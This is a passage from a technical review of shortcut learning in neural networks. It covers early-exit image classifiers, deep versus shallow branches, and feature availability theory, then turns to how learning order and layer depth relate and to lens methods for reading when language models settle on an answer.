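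Their main network is a ResNet-18 with an exit after each of its four groups of layers. Each exit scores every class at every location in the image, then averages the scores over locations. A small gate at each exit estimates whether that exit's answer is right, and at test time the network stops at the first exit whose gate outputs at least 0.5.

The gates learn from the exits' successes, with a target of 1 if the exit classified a training image correctly and 0 if it didn't. Their scores also set how much each image counts in training the next exit:

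W_j = 1 − g_{j−1} + 0.1

Here g_{j−1} is the previous gate's score. An image gets a weight of 0.1 if that gate would certainly let it exit and 1.1 if the gate would certainly send it on to later layers, so the training of later exits concentrates on images that are hard for earlier ones. The first exit is deliberately biased by weights that favour images it already classifies confidently, and the network never uses it to answer. Every training image still runs through all the layers.

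A separate penalty limits which image locations the network uses. At locations where the correct class scores below its average for the image, the penalty pushes the scores for all classes towards equality.

Shrestha and colleagues tested the network on Biased MNIST, where six features, including the digit's colour and the letters around it, each match the digit 95% of the time. They also used COCO-on-Places, which pastes objects onto scenes. Its main test uses scenes seen in training, but not the ones usually paired with the object. Removing parts of the design gave these accuracies.

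| Version | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| One exit, at the end | 35.9% | 35.0% |
| Several exits, no spatial limit | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Several exits, all images weighted equally | 66.3% | 40.8% |
| Full OccamNet | 65.0% | 43.4% |

The single-exit version appears to have kept the spatial limit, in which case the limit had no effect by itself. Using several exits without the limit added 11 points on Biased MNIST and 1.5 on COCO-on-Places. Adding the limit then raised the scores by another 17 and 6 points, respectively. On BAR, a dataset of action photographs, the full OccamNet reached 52.6% and the ordinary network 51.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

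The spatial limit probably explains which shortcuts the OccamNet avoided, since ignoring parts of the image can exclude letters in another corner but not the colour of the digit itself. The ordinary network was 11 points more accurate on Biased MNIST when the nearby letters matched the digit than when they didn't, and the OccamNet removed this gap. For the digit's own colour, the gap only fell from 46 points to 35.

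### Stopping early was not what helped

The exits clearly matter, but the OccamNet did not improve by using less depth. When every Biased MNIST image left at the same exit, accuracy was 65.1%, 65.5% and 65.5% for the three usable exits. In another test, changing the gates' loss cut the share of images leaving at the first usable exit from 60% to 9%, and accuracy barely moved (65.0% against 64.2%). The benefit must come largely from how training with several exits changes the features. Intermediate classifiers may help by making it easier for the training signal to reach early layers, which Scardapane and colleagues give as a common motive for adding them.

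The OccamNet's first usable exit gives its answer after 12 layers, counting the exit's own, compared with 18 in an ordinary ResNet-18, so it isn't especially shallow. A complete pass through the OccamNet takes about 16% more computation than one through the ResNet-18. Parameter count doesn't explain the gain either, since a wider OccamNet with as many parameters as the ResNet-18 did slightly better.

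The exits also show which images settle early. These figures come from one run on COCO-on-Places.

| Background in the test image | Share leaving at first usable exit | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy if all images went to the last exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual for the object | 54.6% | 94.7% | 85.3% |
| Never seen in training | 13.1% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Seen in training, not usual for the object | 39.4% | 27.5% | 39.4% |

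A familiar background seems to make the network stop early even when it is the wrong one for the object, and most of the resulting answers are wrong. This is fairly direct evidence that a shortcut can produce early, confident errors. Results from the deliberately biased first exit are consistent with this. Its accuracy is 67.2% when objects appear on their usual backgrounds and 11.2%, about chance, when they appear on familiar backgrounds that are unusual for them.

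But running these images through more layers would not have helped. In the last row, about 35% of the images that exited early were classified correctly. The table's figures, combined with those for the other exits, imply that the final exit would have classified about 31% of the same images correctly. On BAR, where every test image conflicts with the shortcut, images that exited early were classified more accurately than those that did not. Early exits did help considerably against the trigger that Kaya and colleagues studied, but that shortcut took effect only late in the network.

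### A deep branch and a shallow branch

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024), in *DeNetDM*, trained a deep network and a shallow one side by side. Each branch, φ, turns the image into a list of features. The model adds the two lists and passes the sum to a shared linear classifier, f:

p = softmax( f( φ_deep(x) + φ_shallow(x) ) )

This amounts to multiplying the two branches' probabilities and rescaling the result, so a branch gains little by repeating what the other already contributes. The researchers test one branch by leaving out the other's features.

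The experiments used digits whose colour matched the label in 99% of training images, and CIFAR-10 photographs whose type of corruption, such as blur or snow, matched the label equally often.

| Data | Branch | Accuracy when shortcut matches | Accuracy when shortcut conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 5 layers | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| Coloured digits | 3 layers | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Corrupted photographs | ResNet-20 | 99.3% | 3.0% |
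| Corrupted photographs | 3-layer convolutional network | 76.7% | 38.5% |

The deep branch learned the shortcut and the shallow branch learned the core feature. (One sentence in the paper's discussion of related work reverses this.) The split depended on the branches having different depths. When both branches had five layers in the digit experiment, either could learn the core feature, and accuracy on conflicting images varied widely between runs. The number of parameters mattered less. The shallow branch learned the core feature whether it had more parameters than the deep one, about as many, or fewer.

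Which feature a branch learns depends on its depth relative to its partner's. A ResNet-20 learned the corruption when paired with a three-layer network, but a ResNet-32 learned the object when paired with a ResNet-50. If 20 layers were enough to make a network rely on the shortcut, 32 should have been too. Joint training seems to amplify a small difference between the branches so that they learn different features.

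Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues trace that difference to decodability. In untrained networks with three, four and five layers, colour and digit both became harder to decode as depth increased, and the digit's decodability fell faster. During ordinary training, colour soon became easy to decode at every depth, while the digit remained easier to decode in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one. In the larger networks, decodability didn't fall steadily with depth. After 200 training steps on the corrupted photographs, probes identified the object with 18.7% accuracy in a ResNet-8, 24.3% in a ResNet-32 and 12.9% in a ResNet-50.

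Their theory concerns a feature's rank, roughly the number of independent directions it needs in the activations. Deeper networks tend to keep fewer directions. If a deep network has room for K directions and a shallow one for 3K, a colour feature of rank K fits in both, but a digit feature with a rank between K and 3K fits only in the shallow one. The idea is reasonable, but the proof is weak. It assumes that both features predict the label equally well, although in these data the digit is always right and the colour is not. In one step of the proof, a feature's chance of surviving rises with its rank, and in the next it falls. The researchers also assume, without measuring the ranks, that digits have a higher rank than colours.

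The shallow branches were all trained jointly with deep ones, so their accuracies don't show that a shallow network trained alone would avoid the shortcut. The method's final stage suggests that depth isn't decisive. This stage freezes both branches and trains a new network, as deep as the deep branch, to add what the deep branch lacks and to imitate the shallow one. The new network reached 85.2% accuracy on unbiased coloured digits, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training, so a network of that depth could learn the digits once another had learned the colour.

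### Predictivity and availability

For evidence from networks trained alone, the best source is the 2023 study by Hermann and colleagues, which separates a feature's availability from its predictivity, meaning how often the feature alone gives the right label. They build each input from two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Each w is a random direction in the 100-dimensional input space, and each α sets how strongly the corresponding feature appears. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without adding information about the label, so it would not affect an ideal classifier.

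Some use of the shortcut can be optimal when the two features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis. Both classify a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, and each is scored on how closely its answers follow each feature, from −1 (complete reliance on the core feature) to 1 (complete reliance on the shortcut). Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's, so a network that scores 0.2 has a bias of 0.5 if the optimal classifier scores −0.3.

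When a shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied more on it than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. In the depth test, the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature but only 85% predictive, compared with 90% for the core feature. Bias toward the shortcut rose with the number of layers in networks of various widths, which is the clearest result against the idea that extra depth helps.

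This result is weaker evidence against a speed preference than it first seems. A single linear layer could read both features from the input. The core feature was weaker but took no more steps to compute, so there was no slow feature for extra layers to make usable. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues passed the core feature through more layers of random nonlinear processing than the shortcut. Networks then preferred the feature that had passed through fewer layers, as the early-layer view would predict, but the experiment didn't test whether a deeper network would overcome that preference.

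Availability also matters in images. A ResNet-18 relied more on a large circle than on a smaller square, even when the square predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, enlarging the bird or removing patches or colour from the background made networks rely more on the bird, without any change to their depth.

### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theory of availability, based on the neural tangent kernel. This is a function, k(x, x′), that describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network it stays almost constant during training, which makes learning much easier to analyse. The kernel has characteristic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the error along each one shrinks in proportion to

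e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

The theory asks how sensitive a trained network's predictions are to the strength of each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the difference between them has the same sign as

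a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

Here a is a feature's availability, and μ is half the distance between the feature's averages for the two classes. μ increases with predictivity, from about 1.04 for a feature that is 85% predictive to about 1.28 for one that is 90% predictive. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, so it is more sensitive to the weaker predictor if that feature is more than 1.24 times as available as the other.

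The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that inputs vary little within each class. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it can't explain why bias grew with depth. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* disputes the assumption of small variation and finds that without it even a linear network can favour a shortcut. Suppose the data form separate groups at right angles to each other, all with averages of length 1. The trained network's weight on a group that makes up a share π of the data is then

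π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the average variation within groups. If σ² is zero, every group has the same weight. If it is 0.5, a group with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. A shortcut shared by most of the training images can dominate in this way without any hidden layers.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature that depends on a combination of inputs and proves that a simpler shortcut competes with it and eventually suppresses it. The proof compares features of different complexity, not networks of different depth.

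### A test that isolates depth

A fair test would train each network separately, since joint training can exaggerate a small difference. It would also use a core feature that needs more layers than the shortcut does. Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data could provide such a feature. They varied how deeply the core feature was hidden in one experiment and the depth of the network in another. Varying both together would show whether extra layers reduce shortcut bias when the core feature needs them.

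Comparisons of shallower and deeper networks should keep the number of parameters fixed, because size can affect the results even when depth doesn't change. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), classifiers labeled Waterbirds images using random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image did no better than 42.4%. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) varied depth and width in several standard networks, but adding layers usually adds parameters, so deeper networks would need to be narrower to keep the number fixed.

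Hermann and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes through the data by default, but networks of different depths may learn at different speeds. Comparing them at the same training loss, as well as after the same number of steps, would help show whether a deeper network relies on the shortcut or hasn't finished learning the core feature.

In convolutional networks, depth also changes the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect one activation. A shallow network with small filters might miss a bird's overall shape, however simple that shape is to compute, because no activation's receptive field covers the whole bird. The three-layer network in DeNetDM avoided this problem with larger filters and pooling, which gave its last layer a receptive field covering the whole 32-by-32 image. Because of those choices and the ResNet-20's residual connections, the two branches differed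 in more than depth.

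## Learned early in training is not the same as resolved in early layers

A network can learn a feature early in training without computing it in an early layer. Learning order is when the network starts to recognise a feature, such as after 100 training steps or 10,000, and researchers find it by comparing copies of the network saved during training, called checkpoints. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through before the network's answer settles, which researchers can measure in a single finished network. A feature can be learned early or late in training and resolved in early or late layers, and researchers are still mostly looking for examples of two of these four combinations.

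| | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | The white patch in Murali and colleagues' KMNIST images | Search target: a shortcut that a network adopts quickly but that shows up late, perhaps the moving square in Boland and colleagues' X-rays |
| **Late in training** | Search target: a feature that later layers compute at first and earlier layers take over | The false labels that Baldock and colleagues' networks memorised |

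### How the two get mixed up

Researchers use "early" for both training time and layer depth, and some methods combine the two. Tiwari and colleagues tested DEDIER's early-layer readouts after one epoch, and Murali and colleagues found suspicious peaks in prediction depth within two epochs. If a readout like this exposes a shortcut, the reason could be the layer, the short training, or both.

"Early" can also describe when a layer stops changing. *Layer by Layer* (2025) examined checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, and found that the earliest layers changed very little after the first phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. But a later layer can start using a feature long after the layer that supplies it has stopped changing, so we can't infer from this when the feature began to affect the model's answer.

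A Waterbirds network that relies on the background after one epoch may only have learned to use a feature it already had from ImageNet pretraining.

### Where the two scales agree

Prediction depth has a close counterpart in training time. Baldock and colleagues define an image's "iteration learned" as the earliest training step from which the network's answer always matches its final answer:

T(x) = min { t : f⁽ˢ⁾(x) = f(x) for every s ≥ t }

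Here f⁽ˢ⁾(x) is the network's answer after s training steps and f(x) is its answer when training is finished. Like prediction depth, this measure does not depend on the true label, so a landbird that the network classifies as a waterbird from step 50 onwards counts as learned at step 50.

They recorded both measures for held-out images in 250 VGG16 networks per dataset. In all four datasets, the networks tended to learn images with a low prediction depth earlier. The results were similar for the other two architectures and for training images. These are averages, though, so a network may learn two images with the same depth at very different times.

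Baldock and colleagues also compared training time with layer depth in their experiment with false labels. For the VGG16 trained with 40% random labels, they plotted the network's accuracy at each training step and the accuracy of nearest-neighbour probes at each layer of the finished network. They plotted correctly labelled, mislabelled and test images separately, and scored the mislabelled images against both their false labels and their original ones.

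The examples the network learns early in training resemble those it resolves in early layers. Early in training, the network put mislabelled images in their original classes, and it learned the false labels only later. The finished network's layers follow the same order, with the original class predicted in earlier layers and the false label in later ones.

An early layer of the finished network has been through all of the training, so the resemblance doesn't mean that it works like the whole network did early in training. Both patterns could instead come from the data. For example, a mislabelled picture of a frog resembles thousands of correctly labelled frogs, which are its nearest neighbours in the early layers and also push the network towards classifying it as a frog at the start of training. A common cause would also fit Kwok and colleagues' finding that most difficulty scores measure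 largely the same thing.

Iteration learned also depends on the network's output, which can lag behind what its activations contain. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that probes on Pythia's activations could decode information about a task before the model's answers showed it. The final step, which turns activations into scores for words, was still developing. Much of its reorganisation happened between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

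Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found a similar delay in small transformers trained on tasks such as binary addition. Probes could decode the carried digit when the model's loss had barely improved. In the finished model, deleting the carried digit raised the loss on 16-bit addition from less than a billionth to 0.03, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect.

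They also compared the order in which features appeared with the order in which a standard algorithm would compute them. The two orders did not always match, and some features appeared at about the same time as features they depend on. So even if a network has to compute one feature before another, it may not learn them in that order.

### Ten thousand features across layers and epochs

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured both scales for individual features. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the activations just before the output layer. They defined a feature's complexity as

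K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(f_ℓ → z)

where n is the number of layers and I(f_ℓ → z) is the usable information about feature z that a linear probe can get from layer ℓ. Suppose a probe gets 0.9 units of information from each of four layers. The feature's complexity is then 0.1. If the four values are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.75. (One sentence in the paper says that a high score means an accessible feature, but the formula and the results treat high scores as complex.)

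A matching score measures how late in training a feature becomes available:

Λ = 1 − (1/e) Σ I(f⁽ⁱ⁾ → z)

Here e is the number of epochs, and f⁽ⁱ⁾ is the penultimate layer after epoch i. The probe always uses this layer, so only the training time varies.

The correlation between the two scores was close to 0.5, so features that are readable only in late layers tend to be learned late in training. But a linear correlation of 0.5 means that one score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Many features could therefore be early on one scale and late on the other.

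Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. The simplest included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks, while the most complex included whiskers and insect legs. After about the third residual block, the residual connections already carried nearly all the information about the simple features, and later blocks changed it little. The network built up the complex features gradually over many blocks. Some of the simple features, such as watermarks and sky, could easily serve as shortcuts, but they didn't test whether any of the 10,000 features in the study was spurious.

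A feature's layer can also change during training. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at every epoch and estimated how much each one contributed to the network's scores. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relationship with complexity. By epoch 90, the most important features were mostly simple. The average complexity of all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% it fell as training went on. They call this "sedimentation", because important features seem to sink towards the input, and compare the process to a search that gradually finds shorter programs.

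If Fel and colleagues are right, some features belong in the table's bottom-left cell, because their computation moves into early layers late in training. There are two reasons for caution. Each epoch has its own set of features, so the top 1% at epoch 90 may differ from those at epoch 1, and the network could have shifted its reliance to other features that were simple all along. The complexity score also assumes that each layer represents a feature in the best form for a linear probe. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly untrue early in training, which could make some features look more complex than they are.

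A readout after one epoch is a poor guide to the finished network. In this ResNet-50, a preference for simple features was not yet visible at that point. The amount of training in an epoch also varies widely between datasets, since one pass through ImageNet covers well over a million images and one through Waterbirds covers 4,795.

### Teaching the hard feature first

Networks usually learn easy features first, so the effects of a feature's easiness are hard to separate from the effects of learning order. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) separated the two by controlling the order. They gave a four-layer network 32 binary inputs and trained it to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other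 inputs was odd. The features were independent, so the network could not use one to predict the other, and it learned both perfectly.

They then measured how strongly the layer before the output represented each feature by calculating the share of the variation in the layer's activations that a linear regression could predict from the feature's value. The easy feature accounted for much more of the variation, and its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

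Teaching the easy feature first made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still dominated, so learning order explained only part of the gap.

Part of the remaining gap came from how it was measured. A network can compute the hard feature in several ways, using different combinations of the four inputs along the way. When Lampinen and colleagues counted variation due to any pattern of those inputs, the gap disappeared, and sometimes reversed slightly, if the network had learned the hard feature first, but it remained large if the network had learned both features together.

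Networks also represented features present in 10% of the examples more weakly than equally difficult features present in 50%. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, raises the related possibility that networks favour patterns that are common in the training data, and learn simple patterns early because those happen to be common.

The first feature a network learned from images was not always the one it represented most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Networks with and without residual connections learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Just before the output layers, convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly. When the images contained three objects and the task included comparing them, the ResNets represented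 colour and texture more strongly than shape.

These experiments mostly measured late layers, so they don't show where a network computes each feature. They do suggest how learning order could affect prediction depth. If a feature learned first accounts for more of the variation in the middle layers too, it could largely determine which images are neighbours there, and therefore the layer at which their predictions settle.

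### A shortcut learned first in a network with one hidden layer

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, gives a theoretical case where layers can't explain the order of learning. Each input consists of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match (the XOR rule). The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

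The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Writing σ for the ReLU function, four units are enough to compute the core feature:

½ [ σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₂ − x₁) − σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂) ]

Two units are enough for the shortcut:

σ(x₃) − σ(−x₃)

Both calculations use the same hidden layer and take the same number of steps, yet the network learns the shortcut first.

At the start of training, the weights for both the shortcut and the core feature grow roughly exponentially. Each step also adds a small amount that doesn't depend on the feature's current weight. This amount is about √d times larger for the shortcut, ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 100 times larger, so the shortcut gets a large head start.

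The shortcut then slows the learning of the core feature. Once the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, those examples have little effect on the weights, so the network learns little else from them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up classifying nearly all ordinary examples correctly and nearly all exceptions incorrectly. This happens even with roughly enough training data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

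If exceptions are more common, the network can learn both features. In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, several units picked up the core feature around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. A simplified model of one unit gives the time at which the core feature overtakes the shortcut:

τ = log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = log((1 − λ) / λ)

w₀ is the core feature's starting strength, and τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If w₀ is 0.01, τ is about 13 when 10% of examples are exceptions and about 59 when 1% are. Changing only the data makes the wait more than four times as long, with the same number of layers.

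Sometimes networks don't learn the shortcut and the core feature in a clear order. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel also trained networks with one hidden layer on features they could learn in stages. Both features had the same kind of structure, but the core feature had 14 stages and the shortcut had seven. The networks learned parts of both at the same time. Debiasing methods that rely on a network learning the shortcut first can fail completely on such data.

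Learning order and layer depth may still be linked in deeper networks. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) describes such a link in residual networks, where lower layers learn an approximate version of the simpler part of a task and pass it on to higher layers, which learn the rest. This seems to only partly support treating learning order and layer depth as one scale, because the paper also describes follow-up work in which the first layer becomes more accurate as the layers train together, so its feature is learned partly early in training and partly late.

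Language models can learn in roughly the reverse order, from deeper layers to lower ones. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracked models as they learned new facts during further training. The middle and deeper layers first developed the ability to extract a fact, and the lower layers later enriched their information about the fact's subject.

### What learning order can tell us about depth

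If an ordinary image classifier learns one large group of images well before another, the first group will probably have a lower average prediction depth. The 2021 experiments tested this in several architectures, but they give much less reason to expect it for a particular image or for a network that started with pretrained weights.

A feature learned early in training doesn't necessarily take fewer layers to compute. In the XOR example, the learning order comes from differences in how fast the weights grow. A deep network could similarly learn a shortcut early because the shortcut is common or highly available, whichever layer computes it. An early-layer readout from the first epoch also doesn't establish where the fully trained network resolves the feature. That requires repeating the measurement at the end of training.

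Researchers could test the connection directly by adapting Lampinen and colleagues' method. They would train a network on the core feature first, add the shortcut later, and compare its prediction depths with those of a network that learned the shortcut first. If images with the shortcut had lower prediction depths in both networks, learning order could not be the whole explanation. However, a network that already classified every image correctly by the core feature might not learn the shortcut. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each feature its own output.

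## How early language models settle on an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, a final step called the unembedding turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To find out when the model settles on a token, researchers turn earlier layers' activations into predictions too. They have several methods for doing this, and the methods' estimates of where an answer first appears can differ by about ten layers.

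### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Most language models are transformers with residual connections, so the simplest way to read layer ℓ is to pretend that all later layers add nothing and apply the unembedding straight away:

logit lens(h) = Norm(h) · W_U

Here h is the layer's activations, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this "logit lens" in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer.

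The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same way as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that this assumption fails for several models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the most recent input token. So if the logit lens finds no sensible prediction at layer 10, the layer may still contain one in a different form.

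Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. To test whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues erased individual directions from the activations at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89), which is a kind of evidence ordinary probes lack.

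The tuned lens is prone to the opposite error, showing an answer before the model has reached it. Suppose a layer represents that a sentence is about the Statue of Liberty, but the model has not yet retrieved the statue's location. A lens trained to match the final answer could learn to turn "Statue of Liberty" into "New York" by itself, several layers before the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the learned correction may hide intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. A probe trained on the correct answers is even less constrained, because it can learn things the model never uses.

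*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that how early a model appears to reach an answer depends heavily on the method used to measure it. The paper's method keeps only the first and last tokens of a multiple-choice question at a given layer and runs them through the remaining layers. On school science questions, it matched the full model's accuracy from layer 18, while the logit lens only began to improve at layer 21 and didn't catch up until layer 28. Because the two tokens still pass through every later layer, this result shows that layer 18 holds enough information to reach the answer, but the answer may not be settled there yet. A tuned lens trained on the science questions reached 70.6% accuracy on them but at most 52.6% on a set of yes/no questions, where SimLens reached 84.9%. So a tuned lens can also miss answers, at least on questions unlike those it was trained on.

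Newer lenses haven't resolved the disagreement. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a lens that replaces the later layers with the average effect that small changes in a layer have on the final activations. The lens's readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model and switch to the next token only in the last few layers. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that this lens did worse than the plain logit lens at every layer tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Some of what a layer contains may not be readable as words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that directions in the activations can steer a model towards a task even when the logit lens can't read them.

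The choice of lens can reverse a finding about depth. Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia 12B learned each example. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all 11 listed tasks, as Baldock and colleagues had found for images. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. On one task, spotting duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens.

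### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top prediction at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of these predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of those common tokens and nearly all the rarer tokens predicted at layer 1. Across the models, they report that later layers replace roughly 60 to 80% of early predictions.

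The layer-1 predictions that survive were not necessarily settled there. A lens that always predicted "the" would sometimes be right, because "the" is common.

Gupta and colleagues call the early predictions statistical guesses, but these guesses could come from the tuned lens rather than the model. If layer 1 contained no information about the next token, a tuned lens could do no better than output the average of the model's final predictions, and its top token would always be a common one. With the logit lens, by contrast, the top tokens in early layers are mostly rare. The researchers think this is because the logit lens can't decode those layers properly.

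To check the tuned lens, they compared the average probability it gave each token in early layers with the average at the output, and the two matched. This rules out a lens that exaggerates common tokens, but a lens with no information would also produce matching averages. They also retrained the lens after cutting the influence of "the" on its training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This is better evidence that the lens's training didn't create the pattern, though it covers only one token.

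They also argue that a biased lens would favour common tokens at every layer, not just the early ones. This is less convincing, since later layers contain more information that the lens can use. The safest reading is that little more than word frequency can be predicted from the first layer. This doesn't settle whether the model itself has a provisional answer at that layer.

### Depth varies with the task

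The depth at which a token first reaches the top rank depends on its type. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Part of this gap arises because early layers favor common tokens, so a determiner can reach the top rank before the model has processed much of the sentence. The pattern was similar when measured by the last time a token reached the top rank instead of the first.

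Answers to factual questions appeared in later layers than determiners. When Pythia-6.9B correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. "City" is easy to predict after "New York". One-token answers appeared at around layer 15. These questions were about a single fact, and questions that chain two facts allow a different kind of shortcut.

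The models answered multiple-choice questions in two stages. In the first half of the model, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks, and the later layers chose between them. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens by copying activations from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", into the same layer of a model answering a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when they copied activations from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them from a late one. The lens predicted the layer of this switch well in three of the four models but placed it too late in Llama3-8B, where words such as "neutral" and lower-case letters ranked among the valid options.

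The copying experiment is the strongest evidence in the study because it changes what the model does. It also shows that an early layer can narrow the answer to four letters without favouring the right one.

### Where simple word statistics sit

There is evidence for early word statistics that doesn't depend on a lens. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the smallest part of a model that can predict the next token from the current token alone, as when "York" follows "New". They froze the model and trained a mask M that switches individual parameters on or off, minimising

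L = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

The first term rewards predictions that match the frequencies of token pairs (bigrams), and the second penalises keeping parameters on. About 10 million parameters were enough, regardless of the model's size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings gave predictions whose errors correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model.

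These parameters were concentrated in the first layer, mainly in its MLP, the part that processes each position separately. In the full models, that layer also shifted the activations sharply from representing the current token towards representing the next one. Removing the subnetwork made the model's predictions much worse, so the rest of the model builds on these statistics even though it usually overrides them.

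Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in the first layer of a model with random weights, though the subnetworks there imitated bigrams less well. The location therefore doesn't show that training favors the first layer for its speed. Chang and Bergen suggest the concentration may come from the architecture and the next-token objective, possibly because early layers receive larger gradients.

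### Early exits save little in recent models

If most tokens settled early, a model could skip many of its layers. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated how many layers recent models could skip at most. Their test let a model stop as soon as a layer's scores were similar enough to the final layer's scores, which a real system wouldn't have in advance. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%.

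| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

These savings are much smaller than those in image networks. They probably underestimate how early answers settle, because Wei and colleagues read the middle layers with the model's own unembedding, as the logit lens does. Wei and colleagues also required the scores to be similar overall, which is stricter than requiring the same top token.

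The decline across generations is clear from Llama2 to Llama3, but GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025, did best of all. It is also an exception to the paper's finding that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are less suited to early exit than ordinary transformers. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less like the final one as training went on. Instruction tuning further delayed agreement with the final layer in a small Qwen3 model.

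Early exit has produced modest gains in working systems. In *TIDE*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) attached small trained routers to an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. While the model read its prompt, every token counted as exiting early, but only 5% exited at layer 11 and the rest at layer 31. Prompt processing time fell by 7.2%.

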